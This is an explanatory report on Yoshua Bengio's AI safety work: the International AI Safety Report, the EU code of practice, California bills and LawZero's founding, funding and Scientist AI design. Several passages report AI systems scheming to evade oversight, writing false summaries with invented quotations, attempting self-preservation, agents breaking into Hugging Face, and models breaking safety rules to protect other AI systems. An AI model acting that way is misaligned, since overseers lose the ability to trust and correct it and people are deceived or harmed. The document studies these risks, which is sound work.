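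The International AI Safety Report was organised around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses, and how people can reduce them. It reported that the computing power developers used to train their leading models was growing about fourfold each year. If that continued, some models at the end of 2026 would require roughly 100 times as much as the largest models of 2023. Experts disagreed about whether more computing power would overcome the systems' remaining weaknesses.

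The evidence on malicious use had grown since May. One system had sometimes done better than human experts with internet access in tests of planning how to produce biological weapons, and an AI company had raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium". Making such a weapon still required a great deal of expertise and equipment, and much of the relevant research was classified. The International AI Safety Report also cited an estimate that current AI systems could affect 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 40 per cent in emerging ones. These figures include jobs where workers become more productive as well as jobs that are lost, and economists disagreed about the balance between the two.

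The International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma" facing policymakers rather than advising them what to do. A government that acts early, on limited evidence, may impose useless or unnecessary measures. If it waits for proof, it may be unprepared for a sudden advance, or too late to respond. The report noted that some companies and governments were trying to escape the dilemma by agreeing in advance which findings would trigger which safeguards. The idea of an evidence dilemma is fairer to both sides than much of the public argument was, but it tilts the reader slightly towards preparation, because a useless rule sounds less bad than an unprepared society.

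In this edition, the authors describe disagreements in the body of the text, explaining who holds each view and why. The contents page lists no appendix of differing views.

### One contested claim

The interim edition, for example, said the risk of losing control over existing systems appeared "negligible" and the chance of extreme failures in future was "highly contentious". It noted that some researchers thought the danger deserved consideration. It added that little research had assessed the risk, and that scientists' opinions could not replace such research.

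Eight months later, the International AI Safety Report distinguished passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and gradually stop checking them, from active loss of control, in which AI systems hide what they are doing or resist being shut down. Active loss of control would require both the ability to undermine control and some reason to use it, so the report treated these as two separate questions.

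The International AI Safety Report listed ten capabilities that could help an AI system undermine human control, including deception, offensive hacking and making copies of itself. Experts agreed that existing systems were not capable enough to do so. However, an outside organisation that OpenAI commissioned to test its o1 models before release found that they had the basic capabilities needed for simple "scheming", or pursuing a goal by evading oversight. The report concluded that sufficient capabilities were unlikely to appear within the next several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule them out.

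The question of whether a system would use such abilities was harder, and the authors set out three kinds of evidence, each with its weakness:

- Training can reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, people with little time had to judge an AI's summaries of texts, and the system learned to write increasingly false but convincing ones, with invented quotations. On the other hand, human feedback had made systems much less likely to produce offensive output.
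- A system can learn the wrong lesson from good training. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for picking up a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old spot. The authors found little evidence that this was yet a major problem in general-purpose AI.
- Mathematical models suggest that most goals are easier to achieve when nobody can interfere, so a capable system with almost any wrong goal has an incentive to escape supervision. Some key models assume, for simplicity, that all the ways a system might generalise from its training are equally likely, which is false.

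The report concluded overall that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and some saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. Almost everyone could accept this summary because it includes the views of both sceptics and alarmed researchers, and the surrounding pages show each side what evidence would change the other's mind. But it doesn't show how many experts held each view, so "some" might mean a handful of people or half the field. IPCC reports attach set ranges of probability to words such as "likely", but this section gives no ranges.

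One change between the editions is harder to defend. The May edition mentioned the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction and noted that its signatories had not explicitly referred to loss of control. The January edition said that loss of control was among the concerns that had led people to sign. Both versions may well be true, but the statement had not changed, and the later wording makes it look like stronger support for that danger. Whoever revised the sentence, Bengio had final say over the wording, and he was one of the signatories.

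### Objections and replies

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign-policy institute, published a paper arguing that the Report project had accomplished a great deal in a short time, but with a narrow scope, a limited set of participants and a brief mandate. Seoighe's requests also implied a wider report. By January 2025, however, the Report covered much more than a narrow reading of frontier risks, with whole sections on copyright, privacy and the environment.

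Bengio and colleagues eventually limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly because a UN panel was to cover wider concerns. The narrower scope makes the document clearer but excludes much of what Seoighe had wanted. The short mandate was easier to fix. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries found a long-term international home for the Report, and Bengio stayed on as Chair.

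A more personal objection is that Bengio alone chose the writers and senior advisers, and he was a campaigner on the subject. He continued to campaign while chairing the neutral review. In 2024 he published an essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, which cited the Report as an example of how widely experts' views differed.

The best reply to this criticism is the list of contributors. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists known for their scepticism about claims of extreme AI risk, both worked on the Report. Narayanan was a senior adviser from the interim edition onwards, and Kapoor joined the writing group for the January 2025 edition. Both returned in 2026, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as an adviser. Their involvement meant that informed opponents could object before publication, and that Bengio kept inviting them, though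 the disclaimer makes clear that contributors did not necessarily endorse every page. The Report's claims were also more cautious than Bengio's own, since the writers he appointed gave as much room to people who expected slow progress as to those who expected rapid progress.

The project's geographic balance is a better ground for complaint. Of the 28 members of the January writing group, 21 worked for American or British organisations. The Panel, which included experts from Kenya, Indonesia, Chile and Rwanda, was the most international part of the project, but its members could only comment on the text.

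Some critics thought the Report gave too much weight to speculative dangers, and Seoighe's complaint about tone was a moderate version of this. The space given to each subject is a rough measure of its weight. In January 2025, loss of control had one of the thirteen sections on particular risks and filled about a tenth of the chapter on risk. That seems reasonable for a possibility that several leading researchers took seriously and others dismissed. Its share rose to about 15 per cent in 2026, after the Report's scope was narrowed.

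Bengio answered that evidence had since emerged. In February 2026 he told Transformer, an online publication about AI, that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and the article cited early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. He has a point about those behaviours, which bear on whether AI systems would try to evade oversight. But the sceptics' doubts were largely about how often an attempt would succeed and how much damage would follow, and the behaviours do not settle either question.

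The Report aged quickly. The text was finished on 5 December 2024, and before it was published OpenAI released early results for a model called o3, which did far better than any predecessor on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a signed note at the front, admitting that many experts, "including myself", had until recently thought one of those results out of reach. He told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. The British rules let him add these two pages of new interpretation, which an IPCC chair could hardly have done to a summary that governments had already approved.

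A note from the Chair solved the problem only briefly. By October 2025, Bengio had concluded that the field was moving too fast "for a single yearly publication to keep pace" (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*), and he began to issue shorter updates between editions. These gave readers newer evidence but presumably left the nominees of thirty governments less time to challenge it.

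## 2024 to 2025: the European code of practice and the California bills

As chair of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio could describe the risks of AI but could not recommend what to do about them. In autumn 2024, however, the European Commission made him one of 13 independent experts who wrote a code of practice explaining in some detail how AI companies can comply with European law. That summer he had also campaigned for a California bill on much the same subject, but the governor vetoed it in September.

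### The code's place under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models duties on documentation and copyright. Under Article 55, the few providers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models, whereas the Report uses the term for job losses and environmental damage. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it.

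The Act gives little detail on how a company should do this, and the code fills it in, much as Bengio had recommended to the US Senate in 2023. But the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can demonstrate compliance by following it, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same duties but must demonstrate compliance in other ways.

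Four working groups drafted the code, according to *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). Bengio chaired Working Group 3, on technical measures to reduce systemic risk, with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar as vice-chairs. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks, and Marietje Schaake chaired the group on governance. The nine chairs and vice-chairs of these three groups took joint responsibility for the code's safety and security chapter, whereas Bengio alone had the final say on the Report.

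The experts published three drafts and invited comments on each. They had received nearly 430 submissions by the time the first draft appeared in November 2024, and more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed in all, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). These included companies, academics, rightsholders and civil society organisations. AI developers also had their own workshops. The final version was due in May 2025 but did not appear until 10 July. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that technology businesses were by then pressing the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act, and that it had refused.

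### From the first draft to the final text

Bengio's group wrote the part of the first draft on decisions to develop and release a model. Under it, a company would state in advance when it would stop work on a model, withdraw it or delete it. The company would also state when such decisions needed input or authorisation from outsiders, including the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the rules for these models.

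The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The company sets the criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them in a document that the AI Office can read without redactions. It must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders influence the decision to go ahead. This allows a company to answer that they never do, whereas the earlier wording implied that they sometimes would.

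The code is much weaker than the licensing Bengio had proposed in 2023. Its drafters had little room to go further, because they were explaining how to comply with the Act, which does not require licences.

The most contested provision was in the governance part of the first draft, which Bengio's group did not write. It would have required companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and appropriate outside evaluators. The drafters left open who would count as an appropriate evaluator and when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive. Companies could also have disputed how much testing was sufficient.

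By the third draft, in March 2025, the duty had become firmer. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the safeguards overall were considerably weaker than in the first draft. But it welcomed changes since the second draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Industry groups objected to those changes. The lobby group CCIA complained of "burdensome external risk assessments", and Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, told Euronews (2025) that the AI Act itself did not require such assessments.

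The legal objection has some force. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, pointed out that a recital of the Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing. It added that there were few qualified assessors and no settled standards for judging their work. It proposed that the code merely encourage outside assessment, and only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor.

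Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, compared companies testing their own models to students grading their own exams. They noted that the EU already required outside assessment of syringes, boilers and very large online platforms. To address the shortage of assessors, they proposed making outside assessment the default and exempting a company only if a four-week search found nobody qualified.

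The final text is close to their proposal. An appendix reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires independent evaluators to test a model for systemic risk in addition to the company's own tests, with two exemptions. One covers models that are at least as safe as a model that has already passed assessment or was on the market before the code. The other applies if the company searches early but cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

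These exemptions roughly match two of the three conditions in the industry submission. The drafters did not adopt the third, which would have let a company with enough in-house experts exclude outside evaluators. The texts don't show whether either submission changed the drafters' minds, but the companies lost on the principle and gained some leeway through the exemptions. The appendix is also much more precise than the first draft. Evaluators should get adequate time, with a suggested minimum of 20 business days for most tests, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Without the evaluators' permission, the company may not store or analyse their inputs or the model's replies. The weakness is that the company still appoints the evaluators.

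### Fundamental rights and the list of risks

Civil society groups objected instead that the code's protection of fundamental rights had weakened. The first draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among six systemic risks that companies had to address. By the third draft, the drafters had moved it to an optional list, which also included privacy. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's own definition of systemic risk expressly covers harm to fundamental rights. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested to the Commission. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they were alarmed that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

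The drafters gave them only part of what they wanted. The final text requires every company following the safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The industry submission had asked the drafters to remove manipulation, but they kept it. Companies must also consider discrimination, privacy and democratic processes when they look for further risks, but they need to treat one of these as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. That probably excludes much ordinary bias, since less capable models show it too.

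In 2023 Bengio had argued that a single framework could cover both present and catastrophic harms. The code shows that this is harder than he suggested, because discrimination was among the risks the drafters removed when they shortened the list. But companies now have a written commitment to assess loss of control, which the Report still described as disputed in January 2025. That risk was on the list from the first draft onwards.

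### Who signed, and what the code can do

Euronews (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. By September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including those five and Anthropic. Many of the smaller signatories do not build models advanced enough for the safety chapter to apply. The list does not include leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

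Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which Bengio helped to write. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, xAI said it "supports AI safety". The company must prove by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright.

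The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose them for breaking the Act but not for breaking the code itself. It has accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but under the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A signatory can expect the AI Office to judge it against the code, while Meta has to defend its own method. After two months of enforcement, it is too early to tell how much weight the code would carry in a contested case.

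Bengio and the eight other experts behind the safety chapter worried that the Commission might be unable to enforce the rules. In a non-binding statement accompanying the final text, they asked it to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, recruit technical experts more quickly and pay them better, and review the code regularly, perhaps every two years. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models would pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or add criteria based on what a model can do.

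### SB 1047, SB 53 and Bengio's part in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had raised a similar difficulty with computing thresholds when he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a state senator, introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required companies training the largest models to test them for dangerous capabilities and take precautions against catastrophic harm. Bengio publicly supported the bill but did not write it. On 7 August 2024 he, Geoffrey Hinton, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell sent the governor and legislative leaders a letter calling the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). The letter also gave the reassurance that the bill had no licensing regime. Bengio had asked the US Senate for a licensing regime a year earlier, so he was prepared to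 settle for much less.

A week later he answered Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist who opposed the bill. In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers*, an article for *Fortune*, Bengio (2024) called the bill a "light touch and measured first step". Newsom vetoed it, and in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) he asked whether a law should apply to models because of the cost and computation needed to develop them or because of the risks they posed. Bengio and his fellow drafters made a related point about the AI Act ten months later, though they favored updating the threshold rather than doing without a law.

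Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a framework. Li was one of the authors (Governor of California, 2025) and led the work with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their June 2025 report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), set out principles and did not propose a particular bill, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. Its acknowledgments list Bengio as a reviewer of the March draft, so he could comment on it, much as government nominees could comment on his own Report.

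In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's second attempt. It kept SB 1047's requirements that developers of the largest models write down how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, along with its whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It dropped the annual outside audits and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. The report led by Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues informed the final provisions, including the structure of the consortium behind CalCompute.

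Bengio's own influence on SB 53 is hard to find. Slides on a California State Assembly committee's website use charts from the International AI Safety Report to illustrate AI's rapid progress. He also endorsed another California bill, SB 813, in an open letter. But the experts he worked with in Brussels had at least as much influence on the governor's report as he did. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair for the first European draft, was a lead writer of the report. Anka Reuel, a vice-chair in Schaake's group, co-wrote it, and Markus Anderljung, another of Schaake's vice-chairs, reviewed a draft of it.

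Bengio's work in Brussels and Sacramento came at different stages of lawmaking, so the results don't show that he achieved more by drafting rules than by endorsing them. European legislators had already passed the AI Act and ordered a code before he began drafting, and the Commission would have needed one even if he had declined the post. He could put requirements into the code, which most of the leading American developers later signed. Californians were still deciding whether to have a law at all, and Newsom vetoed the bill despite the professors' letter supporting it. When he wanted experts to help him design a law, he gave a leading role to Li, who had opposed the bill.

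## June 2025 to September 2026: how LawZero was founded, governed and paid for

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal on 3 June 2025, while he was chairing the Report and helping to finish the European code. Both jobs involved writing about AI systems that companies had built, but at LawZero he wanted to build one himself, called Scientist AI, that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The laboratory started with about US$30 million from private donors. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million.

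### Why Bengio wanted a laboratory

As chair of the Report, Bengio could tell governments that nobody had a method for guaranteeing an AI system's safety, but he could not hire anyone to look for one. LawZero (2025) said in its launch statement that it was founded because the most advanced models were showing dangerous behaviours, including deception and attempts at self-preservation. Bengio called the laboratory his team's "constructive response" and traced it to his change of scientific direction in 2023.

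In an interview for *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), Bengio recalled feeling "desperate" in 2023, with no idea how anyone could fix the problem. By January 2026 he was "very confident" that people could build AI systems without hidden goals, and he credited the work at LawZero for his confidence. He admitted that most researchers concerned with catastrophic risk did not share it.

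Bengio made LawZero a nonprofit for much the same reason he had given in 2023, to keep investors and governments from setting its aims. LawZero said its structure kept it "insulated from market and government pressures" that could compromise safety. The market pressures were easy to see in 2025, when companies were investing heavily in agents because, as Bengio put it at Davos that year, "that's where they can make the fast buck".

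LawZero grew out of Mila, which Bengio had led until March 2025. It became a legal entity only in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), yet it had more than 15 researchers when it launched a few weeks later. The Canadian technology news site BetaKit noted that many of them have ties to Mila, which remained LawZero's "operating partner" after the launch. This let Bengio start quickly with people who knew his ideas. It is less clearly an advantage if those ideas turn out to be wrong, because LawZero would then need people willing to tell him so.

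### Private money

| Date | Backer | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Private donors | About US$30 million | Raised |
| August 2025 | Gates Foundation | Undisclosed; LawZero's total passed US$35 million | Raised |
| February 2026 | Canada | None stated | Letter of intent |
| By September 2026 | Nvidia | Undisclosed | LawZero names it as a backer |
| September 2026 | Canada | C$150 million | Promised |
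| September 2026 | Germany | €100 million, or just over C$160 million | Promised |

LawZero named five donors at its launch: the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter calling for a pause; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of that institute; Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving; Schmidt Sciences, the charity of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy; and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. LawZero (2026) later explained that Tallinn gives through the community foundation, so the group was slightly narrower than it looks.

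The Gates Foundation followed in August with a grant for developing benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero did not disclose the amount, but it had by then raised more than US$35 million, up from US$30 million at the launch, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). The increase suggests a grant of a few million dollars, unless the foundation promised more for later. The US$35 million may also include grants that donors are paying in instalments, so LawZero may not have received all of it yet.

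A later account, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, gives a different sum for LawZero's launch, "$40 million from philanthropic backers", without naming the currency. The outlet is Canadian, and the figure is almost certainly in Canadian dollars. US$30 million is about C$42 million at the rate the news agency AFP used in September 2026, when it converted C$300 million into US$216 million in a report carried by The Times of Israel, *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. If the $40 million were in US dollars, LawZero would have had more money in June 2025 than it reported in August, after the Gates grant. The two accounts therefore probably describe the same money.

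Nvidia, whose chips most frontier companies use to train their models, also funds LawZero. It was not among the donors at the launch, but in September 2026 LawZero named it in a list of philanthropic backers, alongside the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn, without giving an amount. The "philanthropic" label is questionable because Nvidia earns more when AI laboratories buy more chips, and LawZero will itself need many. The World Economic Forum lists one more backer, Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth.

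### The promise from Canada and Germany

Governments became involved gradually. On 14 February 2026, at the Munich Security Conference, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI cooperation. It mainly covered computing infrastructure, commercial research and training skilled workers, and it promised LawZero no money. According to the Government of Canada, the ministers also discussed LawZero, and the declaration named work of its kind as "a potential area for future cooperation".

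Five days later, at a side event to an AI summit in New Delhi, Solomon announced that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to become a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. He did not say how much the government would give. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that LawZero could not yet say how much it wanted.

The sum was announced on 16 September at the ALL IN conference in Montreal. BetaKit reported that LawZero had "secured" C$300 million, and AFP that it had been "awarded" the money, but LawZero itself said it had received a commitment of up to that amount. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* that C$150 million would come from Canada and €100 million from Germany. Together these come to a little more than C$300 million, perhaps because LawZero rounded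 the total.

LawZero said in its announcement that it would use the money to hire researchers, obtain computing power and open an office in Berlin, but it mentioned no conditions, payment dates or research milestones. The words "up to" usually mean that a funder can pay less, for example if the recipient misses a target or spends more slowly than planned. Without the terms, outsiders cannot tell how firm the commitment is.

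The promised US$216 million would nonetheless transform LawZero, since it is about six times what the laboratory had reported raising from private donors by August 2025. But it is tiny compared with a frontier company's spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about US$49 billion in research and development costs for 2024, and the Canadian and German money would have covered roughly a day and a half of that. The comparison is a little unfair to LawZero, since Alphabet's figure covers everything from search to phones, and a laboratory that wants to supervise other companies' models may not need to spend as much as they do. However, LawZero also says it wants to build "highly capable" systems of its own, which are expensive.

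Fear of AI was high when the ministers made their announcement. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and several researchers had since left large AI companies with public warnings. LawZero cited recent incidents of this kind when it explained why the world needed an alternative. These incidents may have made the ministers more generous, but they did not prompt the talks, since Canada had signed its letter of intent five months before the Hugging Face attack. LawZero fitted an industrial policy that Canada and Germany already had. The two countries had formed a digital alliance in December 2025, and the February declaration added a "Sovereign Technology Alliance" meant to make them less dependent on foreign technology.

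### Who runs LawZero

Bengio was president and scientific director at the launch. Within three weeks he was sharing the presidency with Sam Ramadori, who became executive director. Ramadori had run BrainBox AI, a Montreal company that uses AI to cut energy use in buildings. He left after Trane Technologies bought the company, according to BetaKit's *BrainBox AI CEO Sam Ramadori joins Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero*. Bengio leads the science and Ramadori the operations and strategy. LawZero presented this arrangement as preparation for expanding its technical team and raising more philanthropic money. It also gave the laboratory a full-time manager, which it needed because Bengio was chairing an international report.

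In January 2026, LawZero (2026) announced its first board of directors:

- Maria Eitel, the chair, who founded the Nike Foundation
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment and one of the leaders of California's 2025 report on AI policy
- Yuval Noah Harari, the historian and author of *Sapiens*
- Valérie Pisano, chief executive of Mila
- Sir John Rose, former chief executive of Rolls-Royce
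- Bengio himself

LawZero has a Global Advisory Council alongside its board. Former Swedish prime minister Stefan Löfven was the council's first member, and former New Zealand prime minister Jacinda Ardern joined later. An executive search firm, a consultancy for nonprofits and a law firm helped LawZero choose the members and design the structure.

The directors have long experience of government, business and charity. But Bengio is the only AI researcher on the board, and Pisano runs the institute that Bengio founded, which helps operate LawZero. The other directors are well placed to question a budget or a partnership, but they would find it much harder to judge whether Scientist AI is making real progress or whether the laboratory should abandon the design. LawZero may get that sort of criticism from elsewhere. The *Team* page on its website lists several specialists who work at other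 organisations, including the chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and the head of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

The board's duties may also conflict. LawZero asked the directors and advisers to keep the laboratory true to its mission of developing AI as a global public good, and listed fundraising and computing strategy among their priorities for the year. If a large funder wanted something that went against the mission, the people responsible for refusing would be the same people who had sought the money.

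LawZero had about 30 employees in February 2026, when Solomon said it planned to grow to more than 200. A staff that size would need far more computing power, and LawZero has arranged for two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C, to build and run a dedicated data centre for it in Canada. The Berlin office will be LawZero's first in Europe and will house some of its researchers.

### How independent a nonprofit can be

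Nonprofit status largely protects LawZero from investor pressure. It has no shareholders who could demand a return, sell the organisation to a frontier company or replace its management because a rival was earning more.

LawZero also faces other commercial pressures. It will depend on suppliers of chips and data centres, and one of the chip makers is a donor. It also needs other companies to install Scientist AI as a guardrail on their own models. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant. After that, frontier companies could influence its work by explaining what they would and would not adopt. Some of this influence would be healthy, because a safety tool has to be usable to protect anyone.

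The claim about governments has become much harder to defend. If Canada and Germany pay the full amount, they will have supplied about 85 per cent of the funding whose size is public. If they split the cost about equally, either could remove more than 40 per cent of that total by withdrawing. Nonprofit status does not prevent this, since a nonprofit can depend on a government as much as a company can.

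Both governments have also stated openly what they want from the funding. Solomon said it would strengthen Canada's "sovereign AI capacity" and ensure that the next generation of AI is built "on Canadian terms". The same phrase appears in the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which also promises support for "globally competitive Canadian champions". Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, spoke about jobs and helping Canadian industries compete. Wildberger said that building advanced AI research in Canada and Europe strengthened both countries' technological sovereignty. Bengio also said the backing would improve "both nations' technological sovereignty".

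Sovereignty and safety can favour the same decisions. A laboratory that wants to supervise American companies' models is better off not renting its computers from those companies, and a data centre in Canada helps with that. The two aims would diverge if LawZero produced a guardrail that worked. As a global public good, the guardrail should go to everyone, starting with the companies that have the most dangerous models, most of which are American or Chinese. A government that had paid for a national champion might prefer that Canadian firms sell the guardrail, or want to keep it from a rival country. It might also press for a product before the research was ready.

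Having two governments as backers helps LawZero less than it might seem, because both want technology that foreigners do not control, and that wish is the most likely source of trouble. Germany could still object if Canada tried to use LawZero for purely Canadian ends.

The head of an organisation that relies on a minister may hesitate to criticise the minister's policy, even if nobody has asked him to keep quiet. LawZero has been close to Ottawa since at least the autumn of 2025, when Solomon appointed Ramadori, its executive director, to a task force on Canada's AI strategy. LawZero (2025) announced the appointment in a post thanking the government for the opportunity. Ramadori was therefore advising on national policy a few months before the same minister promised to back the laboratory. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in Canada's small AI community, and the appointment is not evidence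 that Solomon favoured LawZero improperly.

Bengio's main answer to such worries is the board. He told Goldman that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that LawZero would face hard decisions about whom to work with and how to share its results. He wanted the directors to keep the work from becoming "a tool of domination" and to ground it in democratic values and human rights. When Ardern joined the advisory council, he said in LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* that the governance structure would keep LawZero's technical direction rooted in humanity's interests.

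This is a reasonable safeguard against an outsider seizing or misusing the technology, but a weaker one against a funder steering it. Well-known directors could embarrass a government by resigning, and two former prime ministers should recognise political pressure, but the directors cannot replace a government's funding. LawZero would be easier to trust on this point if it published the funding agreements, including any rights they give the governments over its results, and set aside enough private money to survive the loss of one government's support.

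LawZero seems to have become more cautious about claiming that its structure insulates it from governments. In September 2026 it described its board as "independent" but did not repeat that claim. Its independence has not yet been tested publicly, and no reported decision shows that either government has changed its research. The promise is also only a few weeks old, and most of the pressure would come when LawZero asked for the next payment or disagreed with a minister.

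OpenAI's history shows why computing costs matter so much for LawZero. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free from the need to make money. By 2019 it needed far more computing power than donors would pay for, so it set up a profit-making subsidiary and took a billion dollars from Microsoft. The nonprofit's board kept the legal power to put the mission first, but OpenAI now depended on outside investors' money for its staff and computers. When the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days.

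Bengio attributes the way such organisations change to "motivated cognition". He told Goldman that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good, and that competition encourages them to see their own work as inherently beneficial. He said he had been guilty of the same thing as a researcher. LawZero's staff could fall into this habit too, since they also believe that the world needs what they are building. For now, the laboratory has turned to governments for the computing power that OpenAI sought from an investor. If Scientist AI works well enough to need ten times as much, Bengio and his board will have to decide where to get it.

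## Scientist AI: the design LawZero is trying to build

Scientist AI would estimate what is true and what is likely to happen, and leave decisions to people or to separate software. Bengio hopes it would have no reason to deceive its users because it would have no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out the design a few months before LawZero's launch and described three uses: helping scientists, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build smarter AI more safely. LawZero plans to start with checking agents' actions. By late 2026 it had a detailed theory and some small experiments, but its main papers did not include a test of a complete system.

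### Why Bengio distrusts imitation and rewards

Developers usually first train an advanced AI model to imitate a vast amount of human writing, then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Bengio's September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes three kinds of reward: for reaching correct answers after a private chain of reasoning, for completing tasks with software tools, and for behaving in ways that human raters approve of.

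Bengio thinks both stages can give a model goals that nobody chose. People write in pursuit of their own goals and often write about staying alive, so a model that imitates them may reproduce those patterns. Rewards add another problem because raters can be fooled and sometimes prefer flattery to the truth. As the January 2025 Report had explained, almost any goal is easier to achieve when nobody can interfere. A system weaker than its overseers may therefore do best by hiding its goal from them.

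Bengio explained that words such as "seek" and "try" are shorthand. A system trained by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing whatever earned it rewards in training, and his argument doesn't require it to be conscious. A larger model with more training is better at finding actions that earn rewards, including actions its developers never considered. He therefore expects misbehaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train their models.

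He offered this account as a set of hypotheses, and it is still unclear how much each stage contributes. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper that places Scientist AI within a wider system of safety controls, suggests that imitation could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, since protecting them doesn't help with the user's task. But if rewards cause most of the trouble, developers might be able to fix it by changing only the rewards. Scientist AI would replace both stages, a much bigger change than the evidence so far clearly requires.

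### Theories, answers and no goals

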